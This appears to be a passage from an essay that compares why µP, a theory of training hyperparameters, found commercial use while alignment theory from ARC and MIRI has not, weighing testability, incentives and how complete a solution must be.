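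µP is also easier to test. A developer can train a few small models with it and see within days whether the same learning rate suits all of them. Nobody can yet test whether a theory would keep a far more capable system under control. Ease of testing explains only part of the difference in commercial use, though, because ARC can easily check its current estimates against a very large number of samples, and those estimates still have no commercial use.

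Companies had a stronger incentive to use the theory of training than to use alignment theory. A company that wastes less computing power keeps the savings, even if its rivals have read the same paper. Yang's co-authors included Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, so at least one company that stood to benefit helped with the research. If an alignment theorist prevents a catastrophe, nearly everyone benefits, and the company that funded the work can keep little of that value. Still, a method that reliably predicted a model's failures would be worth a lot to any company selling AI for medicine or finance, so lack of demand cannot be the whole explanation.

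The biggest difference may be how completely theorists have to solve a problem before anyone can use the answer. µP saves money even though it covers only some settings and nobody fully understands it. ARC would need to explain trained networks, handle real-world data and use its explanations to improve training before it could carry out its full plan. An estimate that works only for random networks is progress towards that goal, but developers cannot use it to make today's models safer.

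The theory of training also had longer to develop. Theorists were already studying infinitely wide networks in 1996, 26 years before Yang and colleagues used such work to tune large models, whereas MIRI gave up on its new research directions after about three years.
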